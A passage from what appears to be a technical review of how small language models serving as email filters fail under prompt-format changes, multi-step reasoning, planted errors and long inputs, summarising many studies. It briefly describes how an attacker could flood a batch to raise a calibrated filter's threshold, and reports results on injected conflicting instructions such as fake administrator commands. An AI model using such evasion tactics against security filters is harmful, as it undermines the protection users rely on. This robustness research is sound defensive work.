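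The percentages are less dramatic than they sound, since five templates with random signs would disagree on 94% of parameters. The templates mostly push the model the same way, with a good deal of interference. Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured the conflict only in their own fine-tuning runs. The conflict may explain why training on many formats helps less than one might hope, but it isn't direct evidence of why a released model from Alibaba or Google is sensitive to a small formatting change such as an added colon.

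### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Batch calibration corrects for a layout that pushes the model towards one label regardless of the message. It takes a batch of $B$ messages and computes the average log-probability of each label $y$, where $x_i$ is a message and $C$ is the prompt around it:

$$\bar{\ell}_y = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_i, C)$$

It then subtracts this average from the log-probability for each message and picks the label with the highest result:

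$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y \mid x_i, C) - \bar{\ell}_y\right]$$

With two labels, the rule can be written in terms of $d_i$, the log-probability of "malicious" minus that of "benign" for message $i$. An uncorrected filter flags a message when $d_i$ is above 0, and a calibrated one when $d_i$ is above the batch average. Suppose $d_i$ is around −3 for harmless messages and around 1 for malicious ones, and a new layout adds 4 to both. The uncorrected filter now flags everything. In a batch with equal numbers of each kind, the average moves from −1 to 3, so the calibrated filter still flags only the malicious messages.

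In Seleznyov and colleagues' main experiment, batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six of them, compared with plain two-example prompting. It needs no training data and almost no extra computation, but it needs access to the label probabilities.

But the method assumes that the labels are about equally common. When the same filter, in its original layout, processes 1,000 messages of which 10 are malicious, the batch average is −2.96, almost the same as the typical value for a harmless message. If the harmless values are spread evenly around −3, the calibrated filter flags nearly half of the 990 harmless messages.

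Seleznyov and colleagues tested this weakness by removing examples from each task until the most frequent class made up 90% of those left. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for all four combinations of true and predicted label and so remains informative when one class is rare. All the methods performed worse, and batch calibration declined the most. Its average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while plain prompting overtook it, improving from 2.9 to 2.7.

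Malicious messages are usually much rarer than one in ten, so batch calibration in this form does not suit most filters. It also makes the verdict on one message depend on the others in the batch, so a sender who adds many suspicious-looking messages raises the average that a real attack has to exceed to be flagged. An operator could instead compute the label averages once, on a balanced set of labelled messages, and keep them fixed. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that calibration needs a reliable estimate of how common each class is, but they did not test fixed averages.

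Template ensembles put each message through the model in $N$ formats $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and average the label probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

Averaging the predicted probabilities over five formats significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but took five times as much computation. Accuracy fell below that of plain prompting, because one bad format can pull the average too far. For example, if four formats give "malicious" a probability of 0.55 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the mean is 0.45 and the message is not flagged. A majority vote would flag it by four to one.

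Seleznyov and colleagues tested such a vote on ten of the tasks with two large models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The average spread fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, with no loss of accuracy. On the same tasks, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had average spreads of 16 and 19 points with plain prompting. Small models therefore have more to gain from voting, but they tested it only on the large ones.

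They also tested sensitivity-aware decoding, which replaces 15% of the input tokens at random, measures how much the prediction varies, and penalises answers that vary a lot:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\, s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the measured sensitivity and $\alpha$, set to 0.7, controls the weight of the model's own probability. The method had the worst average rank of the five with both balanced and unbalanced classes. Random token replacements may be a poor guide to the effect of a layout change.

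The simplest remedy is to name the delimiter in the prompt. Su and colleagues added a line telling the model which character separated the examples, and average accuracy rose for all three models they tested and on all three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B gained 28 points on CommonsenseQA, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 on MMLU.

Naming the delimiter narrowed the spread in scores across characters in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened it in the other four, though Su and colleagues describe the result as a gain in robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread grew from 29 points to 46 because the extra line greatly improved scores for most characters but hardly changed the score for the underscore. Naming the delimiter is worth doing for accuracy, but the operator still has to choose the delimiter carefully.

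### Training on varied formats

Fine-tuning a model on many formats is an obvious way to reduce format sensitivity, but it has worked surprisingly badly for changes in punctuation and spacing. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to train eight models on examples in varied layouts. Accuracy rose well above that of the other methods they tested, but the spread in accuracy across formats narrowed significantly for only one model and widened for another. The accuracy gain also depended on training with examples from the test tasks. When the examples came from a general instruction dataset, accuracy fell below that of plain prompting.

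Su and colleagues had no more success when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with random delimiters in place of the usual newline in the chat template. The spread on MMLU was 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. They suspect the training data was unsuitable because it contained no prompts with solved examples.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, got better results with broader variation. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three paraphrases of each version. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The untuned GLM4-9B solved 77% of the test questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. A panel of three judge models scored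 the open-ended and fill-in answers, so misread answers can explain little of this gap. Unequal difficulty explains some of it, since a model can guess the answer to a true-or-false question but not to an open-ended one.

After training on all four formats, GLM4-9B solved 20% of the questions in every format. It solved 17% to 18% when only 30% of the training questions were rewritten. Training on an equally large set of only multiple-choice questions left the figure at 12%, so the gain came from the variety of formats, not the amount of training. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 7% to 13% with the full set and stayed at 7% with multiple-choice questions alone.

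Sadrieh and Štefánik compared ways to arrange the templates during training. They trained on 48 datasets, using one template per dataset in the baseline runs. The other runs used all the templates and either shuffled them, put every template of an example in one batch, or used only one template per batch. They scored the generated answers with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated the comparison with probability ranking. The table shows the change from the baseline to training with one template per batch.

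| Model | Rouge-L, worst template | Rouge-L, best-to-worst gap | Ranking accuracy, best-to-worst gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.308 to 0.449 | 0.310 to 0.199 | 10.3 to 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.210 to 0.363 | 0.419 to 0.271 | 14.2 to 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 to 0.462 | 0.337 to 0.298 | 7.3 to 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.519 to 0.493 | 0.211 to 0.230 | 19.4 to 20.7 |

The two small models gained most, while Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on its worst template than before. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one template per batch, or simple shuffling, and attribute the weaker results when all the templates share a batch to conflicting gradients. But on the two small models, the shared batch gave slightly higher scores on the worst template (0.452 and 0.379) and lower scores on the best one. An operator who cares most about the worst case therefore has no clear reason to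 avoid the shared batch.

The gap between the best and worst templates remained large with every method tested, at 40% to 57% of performance. For example, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.534 after training with one template per batch, but scored 0.634 with the best templates and 0.363 with the worst.

The last column of the table shows that training hardly changed the gap under probability ranking, even for the small models whose generated answers became much steadier. These models seem to have learned to write answers in the expected form under more templates, while the relative probabilities they assigned to the answers still varied about as much as before. Sadrieh and Štefánik regard ranking as the less informative measure because it supplies the possible answers and can hide changes in what the model would write. Most ranking accuracies were around 50% on tasks with few options, which also leaves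 less room for differences to show. A filter that generates its verdict would still benefit from the steadier generated answers.

Two more elaborate methods add a term to the training objective. The consistency method PPCL shows the model the same example in two formats and penalises differences between the resulting output probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{1} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{2} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2)$$

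The first two terms are the ordinary training errors for the two formats, and the weights $\lambda$ determine how much each term counts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The contrastive method CoIN instead adds a term that pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but differ in meaning.

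Neither method reliably did better than the simpler ways of arranging templates. PPCL made both Llama models' outputs more consistent on the kinds of task they had trained on, but on unseen tasks it left Llama-3.2-1B less consistent than any other multi-template method did. CoIN separated prompts by meaning very clearly at the answer position, where training had applied the extra term, but most of that advantage had disappeared at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to generate. Among the larger models, however, CoIN gave Qwen3-8B its highest average score, and PPCL gave Llama-3.1-8B its highest ranking accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues also tried the consistency term with LoRA and found a wider spread and lower accuracy than with varied formats alone.

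Sadrieh also tried to remove the gradient conflict directly. His method, Prompt-TIES, computes a gradient for each template, discards the smallest changes, and determines whether the remaining changes to each parameter are mostly increases or decreases. It then averages only the changes in that direction. This and a related method nearly halved the variation on individual examples in the models where he updated all the parameters, with little loss of accuracy.

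That restriction fits a pattern in the other training results. Training with LoRA did little to improve robustness in Seleznyov and colleagues' eight models, Su and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B, and Sadrieh and Štefánik's two larger models. Updating all the parameters produced clearer gains in Sadrieh and Štefánik's two smallest models and Liu and colleagues' GLM4-9B. The studies varied different things, from single characters to whole question types, so the pattern could have another explanation. LoRA needs fewer computing resources, so it is the method an organisation with a single graphics card is most likely to use.

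## How small models fail at multi-step reasoning

Even with a well-chosen prompt format, an email filter can give the wrong verdict because the model makes a reasoning error. Some emails look harmless line by line, and the attack is clear only when several facts are combined. For example, the sender may claim to be the payroll department, which writes from one particular domain, while the reply address belongs to another. The model has to combine these facts in steps, and it can make a mistake at each one.

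### How errors add up

The simplest account of this process makes three assumptions. The model gets every step right with the same probability $p$, a mistake at one step makes mistakes elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps without error with probability

$$P(n) = p^n$$

A model that gets 99% of single steps right would complete 10 steps correctly 90% of the time, 50 steps 61% of the time and 128 steps only 28% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate $s$:

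$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task correctly, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer, so two models that look almost equal on short questions can differ greatly on long ones.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether $p$ stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of its five-letter words. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

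All the models except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. A 50% success rate over 15 steps corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below the accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant $p$ was too optimistic, and a test of single steps would have overestimated how far these models could go.

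### Long chains, irrelevant rules and contradictions

Islam and colleagues gave their sixteen models a task that looks harder, following a chain of up to 128 if-then rules. In a chain of three, the rules are "if X0 then X1", "if X1 then X2" and "if X2 then X3". Given that X0 is true, the model has to determine whether X3 is true. The real prompts used random, meaningless labels, and every model received the same 20 prompts at each chain length.

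All five small instruction-tuned models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.3 8B) answered every 128-step prompt correctly, for a combined 100 correct answers out of 100. According to the formula, even a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would fail on about 12 of 100 such chains.

However, the models can't have worked through 128 steps in writing, because Islam and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens. The correct answer to every prompt of this kind was also "True", so a model could get a perfect score without following the chain by always answering "True". In the running-total task, no fixed answer works, and the model has to carry a changing number from one turn to the next. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that small models can follow long chains of reasoning.

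Some reasoning-tuned models did worse, even though they had room to write out their steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1, answered 70% of the 128-step prompts correctly. It must have scored at least 95% with 64 steps, because the researchers stopped testing a model once it fell below that level. If $p$ were constant, a score of 95% at 64 steps would fall to 90% at 128. The model's score fell more than that, as in the running-total task, although with only 20 prompts, luck could have affected the result.

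In the second test, Islam and colleagues kept the chain at four rules and mixed in between 1 and 128 distractors, which are rules about unrelated labels. Most models did well with up to 32 distractors. With 128, Phi-4-mini, the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B each fell to 80%, while Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes. The 14-billion-parameter version of R1 dropped the most, to 65% with 64 distractors. The correct answer was again always "True", so these mistakes also show that at least some models did more than repeat one answer.

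The third test introduced a contradiction. Here is an example with one distractor:

```
If X0 then X1. If X1 then X2. If X2 then X3.
If X3 then X4. If X4 then X5.
If Y0 then Y1.
X0 holds.
X2 is false.
Is X5 true?
```

The first two rules and X0 imply X2, but the prompt also states that X2 is false. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. They contradicted X2 instead of X5 so that a model couldn't find the conflict just by comparing that statement with the question.

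The same five instruction-tuned models scored 0%, usually because they followed the chain and answered "True". The reasoning-tuned models did better, but none reached 95%. The table gives the share of "Indeterminate" answers when the contradiction came before the chain and when it came after. Each figure is based on 20 prompts, so it is approximate.

| Model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
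|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 2.3B, reasoning | 50% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning | 10% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 75% | 70% |
| Five small instruction-tuned models | 0% | 0% |

Together, the first four models answered "Indeterminate" to 77.5% of the prompts with the contradiction at the end and to 45% of those with it at the beginning. If a filter's model behaves the same way, a disqualifying fact at the top of an email has less effect than one near the question. But the 14-billion-parameter R1 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did better with the contradiction first, so operators can't assume the end of the prompt is always the best place for important facts.

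This test is open to a serious objection. The prompt limited the models to the stated rules and three one-word answers, but it didn't specify "Indeterminate" as the answer when the premises conflict. That word could reasonably mean that the rules don't settle the question, and here an unbroken chain leads to X5. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" and "False" are both valid conclusions.

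Islam and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that the correct label changed from always "True" in the first two tests to always "Indeterminate" in the third. A strong preference for "True" would produce 100% and then 0% even if the model had noticed every contradiction. To separate these explanations, researchers would need prompts with mixed correct answers and a version that explains how to handle contradictions.

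Small models may therefore be able to detect a contradiction even though they scored 0% with an ordinary prompt. The operator still gets a wrong verdict, but may be able to fix this just by telling the filter how to answer when two facts conflict.

### Disturbed problem text

In GSM-Symbolic, an early and much-cited study of changes to the problem itself, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) generated new versions of school maths problems from templates. They found that adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65% in an older generation of models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used the same 100 underlying problems to test Phi-4-mini and three commercial models.

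Golsefid altered the problems in several ways, each at up to five levels of severity, and used automatic checks, some done by another language model, to discard versions that changed the meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more.

| Change to the problem | Phi-4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 89.3 | 98.0 |
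| Rewording | 68.5 | 86.7 | 96.5 |
| Different layout | 73.2 | 81.2 | 98.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 72.9 | 68.3 | 96.6 |
| Inessential padding | 77.6 | 64.8 | 99.0 |
| Misspellings and corrupted text | 47.2 | 85.3 | 98.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 56.1 | 69.2 | 87.1 |

Misspellings and corrupted text lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 25 points but hardly affected o4-mini. Irrelevant sentences and padding didn't hurt Phi-4-mini, but they lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than 20 points. Layout changes didn't hurt Phi-4-mini either. The layout result is consistent with the wide spreads that other researchers found, because Golsefid's prompts contained no worked examples and the parser accepted several answer formats.

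Conflicting instructions are closest to what an attacker might write. Golsefid left the problem intact and added instructions that ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from a system administrator. All four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-4o-mini did so at the second level of severity, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at the fifth.

Golsefid also rewrote problems so that they had no answer, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply recognised this. All four models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 when essential information was missing. When the problem had an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini scored 0.47, but the three commercial models scored only 0.07 or 0.08 because they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

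This is surprising, since Phi-4-mini scored zero on Islam and colleagues' contradictions. It may have done better on Golsefid's test because it wrote out a full solution, whereas the logic test allowed only a short reply. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote out its solutions and still did badly. Golsefid also didn't check the judge against human graders, so the result is poor evidence that the small model is better than the commercial ones at spotting impossible premises. It does strengthen the suspicion that the prompt partly caused the zero on the logic test.

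Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text much more severely. They applied 13 reversible transformations to problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Some reversed the letters of each word, some alternated the words of two problems, and others wrote the text into a grid along a zigzag path. If the model needed a rule to recover the original, the prompt explained it.

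Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the only small model in the study, and by 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by an average of 52%, but mainly because the model refused to process the scrambled prompts.

The models handled double negatives and redefined words fairly well. They did much worse when a transformation broke words into separate characters, probably because the tokenizer then produced sequences unlike those in the training text. Such a prompt requires both decoding and mathematics, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in either. Everyday messages also contain far more misspellings than ciphers, so Golsefid's results are the better guide to them.

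### Errors planted in the solution

A model may also receive a mistake from another program or an earlier step. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied this in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each type of alteration and compared the results from the correct and altered beginnings.

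In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend and then gives away half of the total. The altered solution correctly puts the friend's gift at 42 buttons, but then adds 14 to get 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. In a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash described the planted error as a typo and recalculated the result.

| Model | Total parameters | Correct beginning | Beginning with arithmetic error |
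|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral Large | 675B | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685B | 98% | 92% |

Aravindan and Kejriwal summarise the loss from arithmetic errors as 50% to 60% for 3-billion-parameter models and 5% to 10% for models above 100 billion. The first range comes from two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The four models above 100 billion parameters in the table lost 3 to 8 points. All four are mixture-of-experts models that use only 17 to 41 billion parameters per token, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in total size.

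Other disturbances did less harm. When the altered solution switched units, for example from minutes to seconds, Ministral 3B lost 33 points and the other small models in the table lost 6 to 11. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, since many questions didn't specify a unit. A false statement attributed to the author of the problem lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 17 points, even though the correct calculation came directly before it. Leaving out intermediate steps and asking for the answer straight away lowered Ministral 3B's score by 15 points and Ministral 8B's by 10.

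Adding unnecessary remarks made almost no difference, except that Ministral 3B lost 6 points. But this was an easy test, because the altered text still contained the correct solution and a model could often copy the answer.

A small model tends to build on a wrong intermediate result even when the original problem has all the information needed to correct it. The task may encourage this, since asking a model to finish a solution implies that the beginning is correct. The same risk exists when one program extracts facts from an email and a small model interprets them. Aravindan and Kejriwal recommend checking calculations outside the model. Similarly, a mail filter could use ordinary code to compare domains or count failed logins, then give the model the results.

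### Interference from a model's own reasoning

Planted errors resemble a model's own earlier mistakes, which remain in its context. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes in the running-total task by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones. This let them control the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping its length and format the same.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the beginning even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the history caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes. Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption behind $p^n$, because one error raises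 the probability of the next.

Unrelated earlier reasoning can also interfere with the current problem. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated AIME problems in one reply and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem after working through the others.

They also measured attention in three of those models as the models solved the last of four problems. In the middle and later layers, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention went to the earlier problems and their solutions, which a later section discusses as dilution. This result is consistent with interference but doesn't prove that the lost attention caused the errors.

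In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy 34 models lost when problems were combined into groups. They placed every problem once in each position of a group so that position couldn't bias the average. The table compares three sizes of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen on easy problems (GSM8K), harder ones (MATH500) and competition problems (AIME 2024). In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on single problems and the second is average accuracy over several group sizes.

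| Model size | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84.6% to 70.2% | 83.4% to 42.5% | 29.2% to 5.0% |
| 7B | 89.5% to 89.1% | 93.0% to 66.8% | 54.2% to 16.5% |
| 32B | 95.5% to 95.5% | 94.6% to 89.0% | 72.9% to 52.5% |

On single MATH500 problems, the 7B model was less than 2 points behind the 32B model, but it was 22 points behind when each had to solve several at once. The 7B model's score barely fell on the easy problems, so the loss depends on problem difficulty as well as model size. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overthinking, in which models write far more reasoning than a problem requires.

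These experiments don't fully separate the effect of a model's reasoning from the effect of the other problems in the prompt. Older information can interfere even without long solutions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes research in which earlier information disrupted the retrieval of later updates much more in language models than in people. In a long email thread, for instance, an approval that someone later withdrew might still influence the model's verdict.

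When messages require several steps of reasoning, using a fresh context for each one is safer than putting ten into one prompt. Batching can save computation and may work for obvious spam, since earlier researchers had some success with batches of simple classification questions.

### Wrong reasoning and exhausted output budgets

A model that reaches its token limit before answering might have answered correctly with more tokens. How researchers count these unfinished replies can completely change the result. Islam and colleagues excluded them, while Golikov and colleagues counted them as failures.

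In the logic test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus finished only 3 of its 20 attempts at 128-step chains. It got all 3 right, but its perfect score would fall to 15% if unfinished attempts counted as failures. The other 17 ran out of space because the prompt and the reply had to share a window of 8,192 tokens on a small graphics card. Another copy of the model, with a window of 32,768 tokens on a larger card, scored 95%, so the low completion rate was mainly due to lack of space rather than faulty logic.

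Allowing longer replies doesn't always help. Golikov and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per reply for their scrambled problems. Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems whose text was written around the edge of a rectangle. Its replies to them averaged 27,000 tokens, so many probably ended at the limit. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved about 1% of the problems written in vertical zigzags. Its replies averaged 13,000 tokens, so no more than about 40% of them can have reached the limit, and most finished with a wrong answer or none.

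When Pan and colleagues raised the output limit for grouped problems from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy barely changed. The large losses in their experiment therefore come mostly from the reasoning, not from the limit.

Raising the limit on reply length helps with a missing or wrong verdict only if the reply was too long, so the operator of a filter needs to know the cause. Logging whether each reply finished or reached the limit is enough to tell whether length was the problem.

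### What size and reasoning training change

Larger size helps models most against planted arithmetic errors. Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with a planted error by its accuracy without one, then compared this ratio with the model's parameter count. For a model ten times larger, the ratio was about 0.19 higher with arithmetic errors, 0.07 higher with changed units and 0.03 higher with skipped steps or false claims. They guessed the sizes of the five closed models, so these exact differences are uncertain, but among the open models alone, the larger ones also lost much less accuracy to arithmetic errors.

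In the running-total task, larger models completed more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning before each answer worked better. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the history did not affect recent reasoning models. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps within one reply. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, couldn't complete four steps without written-out reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, could complete more than 100.

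Larger instruction-tuned models did almost no better on contradictions. Islam and colleagues tested models with 24 and 27 billion parameters on 320 prompts each, and the models scored 0.3% and 0%. Reasoning helped some models but not others. Gemma 4 12B scored 0% as an instruction-tuned model and only 7.5% in a version that reasoned first, whereas the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma scored 67.5% with reasoning.

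Reasoning training can increase the interference between problems. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen beat Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, by 10 points on single MATH500 problems. On grouped problems, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 42.5% and the instruction-tuned model scored 53.9%.

How long a model reasons seems to matter more here than whether it reasons. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, trained to control the length of its reasoning, scored 83.4% on single problems, the same as R1-Distill-Qwen, and 73.2% on grouped ones. S1.1-32B, a reasoning model more than 20 times larger, fell from 90.4% to 53.9%. For a filter that has to keep several problems apart in one context, a small model trained to reason briefly may therefore be a better choice than a much larger one without that training.

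## How much small models lose as the input grows

Putting several problems into one prompt makes each harder and lengthens the prompt, and length can lower accuracy even when there is only one question. A mail filter gets long inputs whenever a message quotes fifty earlier replies or has a contract attached. The accuracy it loses on them depends on what it has to do with the text, which differs a good deal between tests.

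### What the tests ask a model to do

The oldest kind of long-input test is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter puts one sentence, such as "The delivery code is 4471", somewhere in a long unrelated text and asks for the code. A correct answer shows that the model can find a statement when the prompt tells it what to look for. RULER, a widely used set of artificial tests from 2024, includes harder versions with codes for many different names, several codes for one name, or several questions at once.

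Other tests require the model to keep track of many facts, and missing one can make the answer wrong. The model may have to count how often something happens across a long text, or read a list of links between points and work out which points are two steps away from a given one.

A needle test is much harder when the question and the planted sentence share no words, because the model can't find the sentence by matching them. For example, an email thread might mention that Dana's new office faces the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who works in Paris. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly with short texts and 69.7% with 32,000 tokens. A mail filter's task is closer to this than to the ordinary needle test, because its instructions mention fraud or impersonation and a fraudulent email usually contains neither word.

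In document tests, the model answers questions about books, reports or collections of records, so it has to find facts, understand them and combine them. Conversation tests spread the requirements of one task over several turns, and the model has to combine them as they arrive.

### Effective context length

The effective context length is the input length up to which a model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. If $A(L)$ is the accuracy at length $L$ and $\tau$ is the required accuracy, then

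$$L_{\text{eff}}(\tau) = \max\{L : A(L') \ge \tau \text{ for every tested length } L' \le L\}$$

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2025, has an advertised context window of about 262,000 tokens. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured its accuracy on questions about collections of documents. It answered 79.4% correctly at 32,000 tokens, 59.6% at 128,000 and 51.5% at 200,000. If an operator requires 75% accuracy, the effective length is 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the advertised window, though the true limit lies between 32,000 and 128,000 because Roig tested no lengths in between. If 55% is enough, the effective length is 128,000 tokens.

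The same model does better on needle tests. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the unmodified Qwen model as a baseline for a new attention design. On RULER's needle tests, the baseline's accuracy held up until about 128,000 tokens, then fell to 48.2% at 256,000 and 24.7% at a million. On Roig's documents, the model had already lost 20 points at 128,000 tokens, so the effective length for finding a planted sentence is a poor guide to the effective length for answering questions.

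These baseline figures call for some caution because Chen and colleagues wanted to show that their own design was better and had little reason to get the best out of the model they compared it with. An input of 256,000 tokens also nearly fills that model's window, and a million tokens is four times what it is meant to accept.

Their modified model, which they also trained on another 159 billion tokens, still scored 94.8% at a million tokens. Qwen2.5-14B-1M, a 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained for long inputs, scored 90% at 256,000 tokens. A small model can therefore do well on long needle tests if its developers design and train it for them.

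Some researchers set the required accuracy relative to the model's own score on short inputs. This separates the effect of length from general ability, but it can make a poor model look good. In Roig's tests, Llama 3.2 1B scored 24.8% at 32,000 tokens and 28.6% at 128,000. By a relative standard, its effective length is at least 128,000 tokens, even though it gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong at both lengths. The absolute standard is more useful for a security decision.

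### Questions about long document collections

Roig tested 35 open models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000, processing 172 billion tokens in total. A program filled a database with invented facts and then generated the documents from templates, so every question had a known answer and no model could have seen the documents in training.

About a third of the questions asked for a fact from one document. Another third required the model to combine several documents, for instance by counting or adding. The rest were trap questions about people or things that appeared nowhere in the collection, or about details that a document left out. Any specific answer to a trap question counted as a fabrication. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses the next token). He reported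 results from the temperature with the best overall accuracy, so his figures show the models at close to their best.

As the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 3.2 to 28.3 points, and one model improved slightly. Fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models, with a median change of under 3 points. For most models, the larger part of the decline came from questions that did have an answer, although Roig writes that fabrication drives much of it.

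Six of the 26 models have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Their overall scores can mislead because correctly avoiding a trap counts as a right answer. Roig's published subscores are consistent with traps making up about 34% of the questions, which makes it possible to estimate scores without them. The middle column below uses these estimates, assuming the same mix of questions at both lengths. Each cell shows the change from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

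| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions with an answer (calculated) | Fabricated answers to traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (August 2025) | 79% to 60% | 82% to 55% | 26% to 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% to 44% | 51% to 32% | 40% to 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% to 31% | 35% to 25% | 42% to 57% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro, 3B | 38% to 31% | 34% to 21% | 54% to 50% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 7B | 33% to 21% | 39% to 25% | 79% to 86% |
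| Llama 3.2 1B | 25% to 29% | 11% to 6% | 47% to 28% |

The small models' overall scores fell by a median of 10.8 points, about the same as for the whole group. On answerable questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 19 points and Qwen3 4B lost about 27. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 4B answered only about 40% of these questions correctly, roughly half its share at 32,000 tokens.

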